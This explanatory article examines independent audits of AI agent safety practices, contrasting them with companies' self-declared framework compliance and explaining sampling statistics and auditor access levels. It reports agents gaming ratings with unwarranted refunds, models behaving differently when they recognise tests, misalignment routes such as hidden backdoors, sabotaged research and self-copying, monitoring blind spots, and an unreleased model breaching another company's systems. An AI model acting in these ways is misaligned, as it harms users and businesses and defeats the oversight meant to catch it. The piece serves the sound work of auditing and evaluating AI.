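# Independent audits of AI agent safety practices and what they verify beyond a company's own declaration

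## AI agents, safety claims and the kinds of check

In an independent audit of an AI agent, people outside the company that makes the agent examine whether it or the company's practices meet criteria fixed in advance, then report their conclusion. Audits have a long history in accounting and aviation but are new in AI, where companies mostly describe their own precautions. They publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks they track and what they will do about them, and then state that they follow these frameworks. Such a statement is called self-declared conformance when no outsider has checked it.

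### What an agent consists of

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it plan and take actions with tools, with limited human involvement. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent runs in a loop. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is complete or a person has to step in. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, counted a system as an agent only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and could change things on a computer.

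Lists of an agent's parts differ slightly. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the model, the tools and the instructions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment the agent runs in. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, uses "harness" more broadly, for all the software between the model's output and its effects, and includes memory, permissions and recovery procedures among the things to evaluate. The people who approve, watch, correct or stop the agent also belong on the list, because some safeguards consist of a person with the power to refuse.

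In an invented example, a software company sells a customer-service agent to online shops. The agent uses a model from a large AI developer and has tools to look up orders, send emails and issue refunds. It also has persistent memory, meaning that it stores notes on each customer and reuses them in later sessions. Its permissions cover refunds up to $500, and a member of the shop's staff has to approve anything larger. Refunds are a realistic choice because OpenAI lists "authorizing large refunds" among the actions that should trigger human oversight until the agent has proved reliable.

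The approval step sits outside the model. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* describes the usual sequence. When the model calls for a refund, the software records an interruption instead of paying, saves the state of the run and waits. The shop's application then approves or rejects the request, and the run resumes where it stopped. Questioning the underlying model therefore doesn't reveal whether this mechanism is switched on.

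### Why a test of the model does not settle the matter

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers, calls it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system from one part of it. This mistake is easy to make with agents because developers test the model, and publish about it, more than any other part. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, but only four came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself. The survey, which stopped at the end of 2025, used public information and letters to the companies, so some companies may have run tests that they kept private.

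The software surrounding a model can change its measured safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three kinds of surrounding software, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. Two of the three kinds made almost no difference on average. The third, which splits a task into pieces for separate calls to the model and then merges the results, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. Some individual results shifted much more, and in opposite directions. On one set of questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse inside the third kind of software, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better.

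Part of this is a measurement artefact, because the splitting step dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the pieces. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions moves scores by about 5 to 20 points even when the question stays the same. The benchmarks also consist of questions and answers, and no agent in the study moved money. Still, a buyer with only the direct scores could not have predicted whether a given model's score would rise or fall, so Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

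Memory gives a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can hold the model fixed and switch the memory on or off. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 short histories of past cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with the feedback that earlier actions had received. They gave these to seven models along with a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose the action that had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the business. Without the histories, the same models made no unsafe choices, so a test without memory would have given them all a clean result. The researchers built the histories to tempt the models, and the models date from 2025, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often current products fail.

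In a second experiment in the same work, similar to the invented refund agent example, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. Afterwards it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. An assessor who tested the agent at round 50 would have seen no sign of trouble. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the same general pattern across a larger set of cases, including customer service. Agents scored as markedly safer without the contaminated memories.

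### Three sorts of claim

A company can claim that a safety measure exists, that the measure works, or that the remaining risk is low. People often treat these as the same claim, and a true claim of one kind can make a false claim of another kind sound plausible.

The easiest thing to show is that a safeguard exists. The maker of the refund agent can point to the setting that fixes the $500 limit, and anyone with permission to read the configuration can confirm it. But the limit might not work, and OpenAI's documentation shows two ways this could happen. First, "a person or policy" may approve a paused action, so an approval step can exist with no human in it. The sample code approves every pending request in a loop, which is fine for a demonstration but would give a real shop no protection. Second, some automatic checks cover only part of a chain of agents. Checks on incoming messages run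 only for the first agent, and checks on outgoing text run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the refund agent passes the payment to a second agent, both checks could miss the refund. OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that causes the effect.

A company may also claim that the remaining risk is low. This claim covers every risk the safeguards miss, and it has no meaning until someone defines how low is low enough. For example, the $500 limit can work flawlessly while the shop loses money, because fraudsters have noticed that a request for $499 never reaches a human. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says its members judge the remaining risk after putting safeguards in place, and that the answer depends on where the model will run and what other risks surround it.

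*Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), similarly distinguishes between auditing whether a system's processes, controls and performance are as claimed and auditing whether the system has mitigated risks "to a sufficient degree". An auditor can confirm that the controls are as claimed and still find that the risks have not been sufficiently mitigated.

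### Who does the checking

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, provides the standard vocabulary for checks of all kinds. It sorts checks by the position of whoever performs them.

- In a first-party check, the organisation that provides the product examines it. Investors in the product count as first parties too. So does an outside consultant who acts on the company's behalf and under its control.
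- In a second-party check, someone with a user's interest does the examining. For the refund agent that would be a shop deciding whether to buy it. ISO/IEC also puts consumer groups here, and regulators that enforce product laws for the public.
- In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

These definitions depend more on who controls the check than on whose name is on it. The AI industry often uses "third-party" more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions of third-party assessment: confirming a developer's own tests, examining its safety claims with different methods, and providing the developer with extra expertise or staff. Outsiders who provide that extra help under the company's direction would be doing a first-party check in ISO/IEC's terms.

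An attestation is a formal statement that someone has shown the requirements to be met. ISO/IEC calls it a declaration when the company issues it about its own product, and a certification when an independent third party issues it. Neither is a legal guarantee. There is no special word for a second party's attestation. An audit is the work of gathering evidence and judging it against the requirements. An attestation may follow, but the audit may also find that the company does not meet the requirements. ISO/IEC's definition of an audit includes a company's internal audits, but in debates about AI safety the word usually implies an outsider. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose audits that require deep access to information the company does not publish.

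A model evaluation measures some property of a model, typically by giving it tasks and scoring the results. It doesn't need a pass mark, and the developer often runs it. An external assessment is any study by outsiders of a company's models or practices. Every independent audit is an external assessment. Outside researchers who spend a week trying to break a model are also doing an external assessment, but it is not an audit unless they judge the results against stated criteria and report a conclusion.

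### What an audit covers and how sure it is

The criteria are the requirements the auditor judges against, and ISO/IEC expects them to exist before the audit begins. "Refunds above $500 require approval by a named employee" can serve as a criterion, but "The agent handles refunds responsibly" is too vague, at least until somebody spells out what it means.

An audit's scope is the set of systems, versions, sites and dates it covers. An audit of version 2 of the refund agent at three shops from January to June does not cover version 3, or a fourth shop that raised the limit to $2,000. NTIA calls disclosure of scope and method critical because without it readers cannot compare audits or judge their value.

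A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure, such as the approval step. Its design is sound if it would work when people and software follow it. Its operating effectiveness is whether it worked in practice over a period. Accountants have long examined both. AICPA (2019), the American accountants' professional body, defines an audit of a company's controls over financial reporting as covering "design and operating effectiveness". Under *AS 2201*, the corresponding standard from PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, the auditor examines management's own assessment of those controls, much as an AI auditor examines a company's declaration. Documents alone seldom show whether a control worked in practice. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviews of safety documents show the intended design but give a limited view of how the system performs under stress.

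Assurance is the degree of confidence that an examination justifies in a claim. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2013), the international standard for checks on subjects other than past accounts, defines two levels. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports that nothing came to light to suggest the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does more work and states that the claim holds, though still without certainty. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels for AI developers.

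### Four claims about the refund agent

Suppose the maker of the refund agent publishes four claims on its website.

1. "Refunds above $500 need human approval." This is a claim that a measure exists. A shop can check it before buying, as a second party, by reading the configuration and trying some test refunds: one of $501, two of $300 on the same order, one that passes through a second agent. The result holds for that version on that day.

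2. "From January to June, no refund above $500 went out without a person's approval." Here the claim concerns operating effectiveness, and it calls for an audit. The auditor should start from the payment provider's records and look for the approval that matches each large refund. Starting from the approval log would miss the very failures that matter, since a refund that skipped approval leaves no entry there. ISO/IEC's word for confirming a claim about past events is verification.

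3. "Stored notes about customers do not lead the agent to break the shop's refund policy." The AI developer's evaluation of the bare model is nearly worthless as evidence for this. The claim needs tests of the complete agent, with the same requests put to it once with an empty memory and once with histories in which generous refunds earned high ratings. The tests should run over many sessions, given the collapse at round 60 in the simulation by Shao and colleagues. An outside laboratory could do this as an external assessment. With a pass mark fixed beforehand and a reported conclusion, it would be an audit.

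4. "The remaining risk of wrongful refunds is low." No inspection or test settles this by itself. Someone first has to set a figure, say wrongful refunds below 0.1% of sales, and the maker and the shops may want different ones. Independent reviewers can then work through the maker's argument from its evidence to its conclusion, looking for the faults that the Frontier Model Forum warns of in such arguments, such as treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there is none. ISO/IEC calls confirming a claim about future use validation, and what it confirms is plausibility, a weaker thing than truth. A careful auditor would tie the conclusion to the present model, the present shops and the kinds of fraud that anyone has thought to try.

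## What a company shows by declaring that it follows a safety framework

The maker of the refund agent can publish its four claims without asking anyone, and AI developers do much the same on a larger scale. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A company that declares it follows such a policy has usually written the policy itself, decided what the words mean, judged its own conduct and chosen what to publish. The declaration may still be true, but how much a reader learns from it depends on how precise it is and how much evidence comes with it.

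### What a formal declaration contains

Manufacturers have a set form for such statements. Under ISO/IEC 17050, the international standard for a supplier's declaration of conformity, the document must include an identifier and name its issuer and the product or process it covers. It must state conformity and list every requirement that the statement refers to. It must also give the date and place of issue, any limits on its validity, and the name, function and signature of an authorised person. A second part of the standard covers supporting documents, such as test results.

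The maker of the refund agent might declare that version 2.3, in its June 1 configuration, meets requirements 1 to 9 of a named document, and that the declaration applies until the underlying model changes. Nobody outside the company has checked this. But a shop that receives the declaration knows who signed it and what would make it false. The shop could not learn either from "we follow industry-leading safety practices".

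### Who writes, interprets and judges

AI safety frameworks change often, so a declaration means little without a version number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, the fifth version since February 24. Anthropic had previously committed to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Since version 3.0, which made the biggest change, it has separated its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. A declaration in March 2026 that Anthropic followed its policy therefore meant something different from the same declaration in January. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an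 excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) changes less often but has a similar problem. Version 2 dates from April 2025. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore first applied that level while revising the document that defines it. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from October 7 to November 9.

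The three best-known developers all keep interpretation and judgement inside the company. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether it is adequate. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". At OpenAI, an internal group advises and the leadership decides, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. According to a summary by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, an internal Google body must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before any broad release. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed several changes but called the new governance section "thin" and found limited external accountability.

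Anthropic gives the most detail about when it brings in outside reviewers. Its policy requires an external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version of the report is "significantly redacted". A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The company's officers, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that elects most of the board) decides whether the redactions are significant. The trust can also request a review at any time. Google DeepMind makes a looser commitment to involve external parties "where required or appropriate".

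Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a report on time without assessing whether the risk is low.

In its policy, Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards in line with how its risk reports describe them or to track and report noteworthy deviations. A safeguard can therefore lapse without breaching the policy, as long as Anthropic reports the lapse. This gives the company a reason to be candid, but it also means that a declaration of compliance is no evidence that every safeguard was running.

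### Having a framework, mapping it and following it

Companies make three different statements about their frameworks, and public documents support them to very different degrees.

Anyone can check that a company has a safety framework by opening the document and reading its date. A careful reader can also see which risks it leaves out and which promises contain words like "aim" or "intend".

When a company says that its framework maps to a standard, it means that someone has compared the two texts and matched their parts. OpenAI (2026) published such a document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. A reader can repeat the comparison and look for requirements that have no counterpart, but this checks only the wording. The maker of the refund agent could match its approval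 step to a standard's clause on human oversight even if every shop had the step switched off.

When a company says it followed its safety framework for a release, it is making a claim about what people and machines did, mostly out of public view. Readers can confirm that OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating before releasing the model, because *Path to Astra* (2026) appeared on September 1 and the model came out on September 3. They can also try some of the safeguards as customers. But they can't tell from the documents whether OpenAI ran each evaluation as described, left out any results, or applied the required protections to every training run.

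In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on what it considered the riskiest work and had not covered all the runs in which models used tools. Nobody could have learned of this gap from the company's framework. OpenAI has since widened the monitoring.

State of AI's commentary *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (September 2026) compared the Astra rating to a company writing its own SOC 2, the report that an independent accounting firm issues on a company's security controls. OpenAI never presented the rating as equivalent to a SOC 2 report, but the comparison is fair to the extent that OpenAI, according to its own pages, classified its own model under its own framework.

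Some statements don't clearly separate what a company has done from what it has promised to do. Anthropic introduces its account of its voluntary commitments as information on how it is "meeting and working towards" them. A reader needs to know which of the two applies to each commitment.

### What the makers of agents disclose

The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey by Staufer and colleagues, recorded where companies disclosed nothing as well as what they disclosed. The researchers chose 30 general-purpose agents from 95 candidates, keeping those that were widely used or came from large or prominent companies. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, from websites, documentation, demonstrations and published policies. A second person reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, and four companies sent substantive comments.

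The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). They found none for 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact (56%). These 240 fields were empty most often for business workflow agents (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%).

| What the company disclosed | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Refers to a safety framework | 15 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
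| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |
| System card for the agent itself | 4 |

The first two rows together imply that at least ten of the fifteen agents that refer to a framework came with no internal safety results, because at most five agents had any. For those agents, readers get the rules but no evidence of how the agent performed under them. The count of four system cards is slightly uncertain, because Staufer and colleagues name four agents in their findings but elsewhere describe ChatGPT Agent as one of only two with such a card. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents operated at frontier levels of autonomy, and the developers of nine of those disclosed no safety evaluations of the agent itself.

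A completed field can still contain little information. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, reported that a security firm had tried to break into its product. The researchers found the firm's name but not its methods or results. Their entry records HubSpot's statement, but they could not assess the quality of the firm's work.

Empty fields also need caution, because a company may have safety practices it hasn't published. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find nothing public, and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. Only one of the five agents from Chinese companies had a published safety framework, but the researchers note that the others may have unpublished ones. They ran no experiments on the agents and excluded those built for a single field. The figures describe what prominent companies had disclosed by the end of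 2025 and do not measure how safe their products were then or are now.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

A company can publish far more than the Index found for most agents. Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of July 15. Anthropic assessed itself under its own policy, but readers can follow and dispute the report's argument.

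The longest chain of reasoning concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe. A model might do deliberately poor safety research, for example, hide backdoors in code, corrupt the training data of later models, or copy itself to computers outside the company. Anthropic then considers misalignment that it has already observed, hidden misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour nearly everywhere, and hidden misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each one the reasoning is roughly:

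*risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × chance that safeguards fail to stop it*

The product is small if any factor is small enough, so the argument can rest on different factors for different kinds of misalignment. Anthropic has seen misalignment in its models, which makes the first factor high for the observed kind. It argues that the harm would be limited and that its safeguards would probably catch the behaviour. For hidden misalignment that affects nearly everything, Anthropic is only somewhat confident in the safeguards and relies on such misalignment being very unlikely. It rates these factors in words rather than numbers, so a reader can't recalculate the product or see how much a factor would have to change to alter the conclusion.

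Much of the argument depends on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. If the claim is right, a record without sabotage is good evidence that there was none, but a model skilled at hiding sabotage would leave the same record. The evidence for this claim is therefore a good place for an outsider to start testing the report.

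Another part of the argument is that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that many of its attempts would happen where Anthropic is watching, and that Anthropic would notice at least one and respond. As a hypothetical example, if monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each of ten independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But if every attempt happens somewhere the monitoring does not reach, the chance is zero, however many there are. Coverage therefore matters at least as much as accuracy, and it is hard to judge from a published description.

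Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low" and that the change mainly reflected greater uncertainty. In April it had rated the overall risk from its Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models". In that assessment, Anthropic also disclosed errors in its own processes and said they showed a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models.

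The August report disclosed a more serious lapse. Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, these filters did not run on contractor traffic, which came to 133 million chats according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After finding the gap, Anthropic retroactively revised one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk, according to the security blog rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

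### The case for self-assessment

An outsider could not have written most of this. Anthropic's staff can examine training data, internal logs and models that the public has never used, including "Model 2", which the company doesn't plan to release. A reader of the public documents would not have known that this model existed or needed assessing.

A company's bad news about itself is also more credible than its good news, since the company has little reason to invent it. The blogger thezvi was at first sceptical of these reports, but changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. The argument is weaker for OpenAI's rating of Astra, because a dangerous level of hacking skill is also impressive. Anthropic's internal rules give some further reason to trust its reports, because hiding a known problem would require many people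 to keep quiet. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

Even so, thezvi's verdict was favourable only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers cannot check from the report itself. GovAI similarly welcomes Anthropic's risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, found that that section of the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion.

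Even an honest declaration covers only the problems that the company knows about. When Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, the filters had been missing from the contractor traffic for nine months, and the company had not noticed. Its staff could have believed everything they wrote and still have given too favourable a rating.

### Scoring the documents from outside

Several groups try to correct for companies' self-interest by grading what the companies publish. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, produces the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts gives companies letter grades based on public material and their answers to a questionnaire. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the public conduct of 16 companies against eight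 commitments from 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

Scores like these add something to a declaration because the companies don't choose the questions or mark the answers, and a common scale makes it easy to see when one company omits a point that others address. A low score can also embarrass a company into publishing more.

But the scorers mostly rely on what the companies chose to release, which limits what a score can show. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had weak security, while others may have had good security but not disclosed it, since a detailed description would help a thief. An auditor with permission to inspect the systems could distinguish these cases, but the score can't.

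High scores can overstate a company's safeguards. Anyone grading Anthropic's public documents between May 2025 and April 2026 would have given it credit for the biological-weapons filters they described. But the filters were not running on contractor traffic, and to discover this, someone had to compare all the routes by which people reached the models with the routes the filters covered.

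## What an auditor can conclude from samples, tests and access

An auditor who finds nothing wrong has learned only about the cases they examined. Buyers also want to know about the refunds nobody reviewed, next month's customers, and the version released after the audit. To extend the findings that far, the auditor needs statistics, assumptions about how the agent behaves, and a decision about how far to trust what the company supplied.

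### From a claim to a conclusion

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, lists three questions to ask about a claim about AI: what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. An auditor answers these in a fixed order. For example, a company might claim that from January to June, no refund above $500 went out without a person's approval.

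The auditor first turns the claim into a criterion that two people would apply in the same way, such as "For every payment above $500, the log shows that a named employee approved that amount before the money moved." The evidence is the payment provider's records, the approval log and the staff list. The auditor draws 300 of these large payments at random from the payment records and looks for the matching approvals. If all 300 are found, the finding covers only those payments, but the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.0% of all large payments lacked approval, provided that the payment records are complete.

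A weak criterion can undermine an audit's conclusion before any testing starts. If the criterion requires only a log entry, a company whose software approves everything automatically will pass. The conclusion also depends on the records being complete, which the auditor has assumed.

### The arithmetic of a clean sample

The 1.0% comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all large refunds lacks an approval. One refund chosen at random is in order with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent ones are all in order with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor asks how large *p* could be before a clean sample would be surprising, and by convention "surprising" means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

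*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the shops paid out 100,000 large refunds in the half-year, the bounds look like this:

| Refunds sampled, none without approval | Upper bound on the failure rate | Missing approvals this allows, of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | about 4,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 1,000 |
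| 2,000 | 0.15% | about 150 |

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean sample of that size would turn up less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance the rate is below the bound, since that also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

Halving the upper bound on the failure rate takes twice as many samples, so an auditor needs a very large sample to rule out rare failures. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Sampling is therefore a good way to rule out routinely sloppy practice, but it can easily miss the rare failures that do the most damage.

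If one of the 300 refunds lacks an approval, the upper bound on the rate of unapproved refunds rises only to about 1.6%, but the claim that there were none is false. A sample with no failures can't prove that claim unless it includes every refund. Here the auditor could check all 100,000, because a computer can match the payments to a log in moments. That would remove the sampling error, but the auditor would still have to establish whether the records are genuine. Auditors still need to sample when a person has to judge each case, for example whether the approver had read the request, and when they test how the agent would respond to requests that no customer has made yet.

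### Where the formula misleads

The calculation assumes that every trial is drawn at random from the situation the conclusion describes, and that no trial affects another. Agents easily violate both assumptions. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, a workshop recap by Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), found many existing evaluation practices ill-suited to systems that act over time, interact with their surroundings and pursue open-ended goals.

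Suppose one refund in ten goes through a phone app that skips the approval step, and the auditor draws 2,000 refunds from the website's records. All 2,000 can be in order, giving an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate, while the true rate is 10%. A larger sample from the same records would make the auditor more confident of the wrong answer. The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters was a problem of this kind. The auditor can avoid it by listing every route by which money can leave and sampling each one. But 300 checks over five routes leave only 60 for each, so even if every check passes, the upper bound for each route is 4.9%.

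Invented test cases can be unrepresentative in less obvious ways. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) counts prompt formats, settings and the context in which the system runs as part of what a test measures. An auditor who tests the refund agent only with short, polite requests in English learns little about how it handles a customer who pastes in a month of angry emails.

Fraudsters cause a different problem because they choose their requests on purpose. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 persuades the agent to pay without approval. A random test of 2,000 phrasings has only an 18% chance of including one that works. A fraudster who finds one will use it repeatedly, and the failure rate for those requests will be close to 100%. The auditor therefore needs skilled people who attack the agent and change their approach when an attack fails. This is called red-teaming. A failed attack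 is harder to quantify than a clean sample, but a useful report gives the attackers' hours, skills and access so that readers can compare them with the fraudsters they expect.

Checking 300 refunds may amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials. Suppose the auditor picks ten shops at random and checks 30 refunds at each, and that every shop had its approval step either on or off for the whole period. The other 29 refunds at each shop then add nothing to the first, so the auditor has made only ten trials, and the upper bound on the share of shops without approval is 26%. Memory also links trials over time, as in the collapse at round 60 that Shao and colleagues simulated. An auditor of an agent with memory should therefore treat a whole run, from empty memory to full, as one trial.

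### When an agent recognises the test

A large, random and independent sample can still mislead if the agent behaves differently when tested. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". Fake customer names, an unrealistically tidy shop or a payment system that never sends money could reveal that the agent is being tested.

This can distort results in either direction. As *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains, a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The refund agent's maker could therefore get an undeserved pass or failure.

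Many models contain the information needed to tell test prompts from real-use prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each one's internal activity. Each probe could separate the two kinds of prompt, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. That is well short of perfect, and a probe's success shows only that the model registers a difference, not that it acts on it.

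Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test or a user is more mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, though models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't, so an auditor can't rely on the reasoning to show whether a model has recognised the user.

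Small average effects are reassuring for an audit of routine conduct, but less so for an audit of whether a model would deceive its overseers, since a model that hides its aims has the most reason to behave well in a test. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. That was reasonable, because more trials would have narrowed the bound on the model's behaviour in tests without showing how it behaves outside them.

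Auditors disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, wants to sample models' behaviour when they don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real interactions doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. The refund agent's payment records from January to June come from real use, so test recognition cannot have distorted them, but they contain only the frauds that somebody tried. To learn how the agent would respond to a new kind of fraud, the auditor has to stage one and accept the risk that the agent recognises the test.

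### What deeper access adds

Another remedy is to look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need deeper access because a deceptive model that recognises tests could appear harmless in them. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's internals, including its weights and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes. Grey-box access lies in between.

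Companies resist deep access because it can expose trade secrets and private data, so it is important to know when an auditor needs it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, its access to the model and the number of queries it could make, then compared performance on three tasks.

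- In a fairness audit, the network estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access.
- In a manipulation audit, it had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or passed off its answer to a different input. Access was decisive here.
- In a lie-detection audit, it judged whether replies from four large language models were lies. Access to a first hidden layer was crucial, and more data and computing power helped modestly. For kinds of lie absent from its training, deeper access did not always help, but more computing power did.

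The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the measured trade-offs can't be applied directly to a commercial agent, but the pattern is still useful for planning an audit. An auditor can check whether refunds have approvals by counting, and could reasonably ask for more records if refused access to the model's internals. Extra queries are a poor substitute for that access if the auditor suspects that the company is presenting answers to other requests as the model's real ones.

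Files and model internals can also be useless without someone to explain them. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. An employee at one of the shops might mention that staff switch off the approval step during sales, which no one would think to write in a manual.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

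Statistical confidence accounts only for sampling error. An auditor who matches 2,000 sampled refunds to a log without finding an error can report an upper bound of 0.15% on the error rate, but that figure is worthless if someone edited the log beforehand. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 address this second source of doubt by grading an audit on how much the auditor checks directly and how much the auditor takes on the company's word.

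| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Black-box queries to several model versions; a few internal documents | Grey-box access; samples of logs; safety documents; staff in several departments | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision | Full access, with tamper-evident logs and physical sites |
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
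| Methods | Private tests; limited red-teaming; document review; key interviews | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; comparing audited and deployed models | Automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams |
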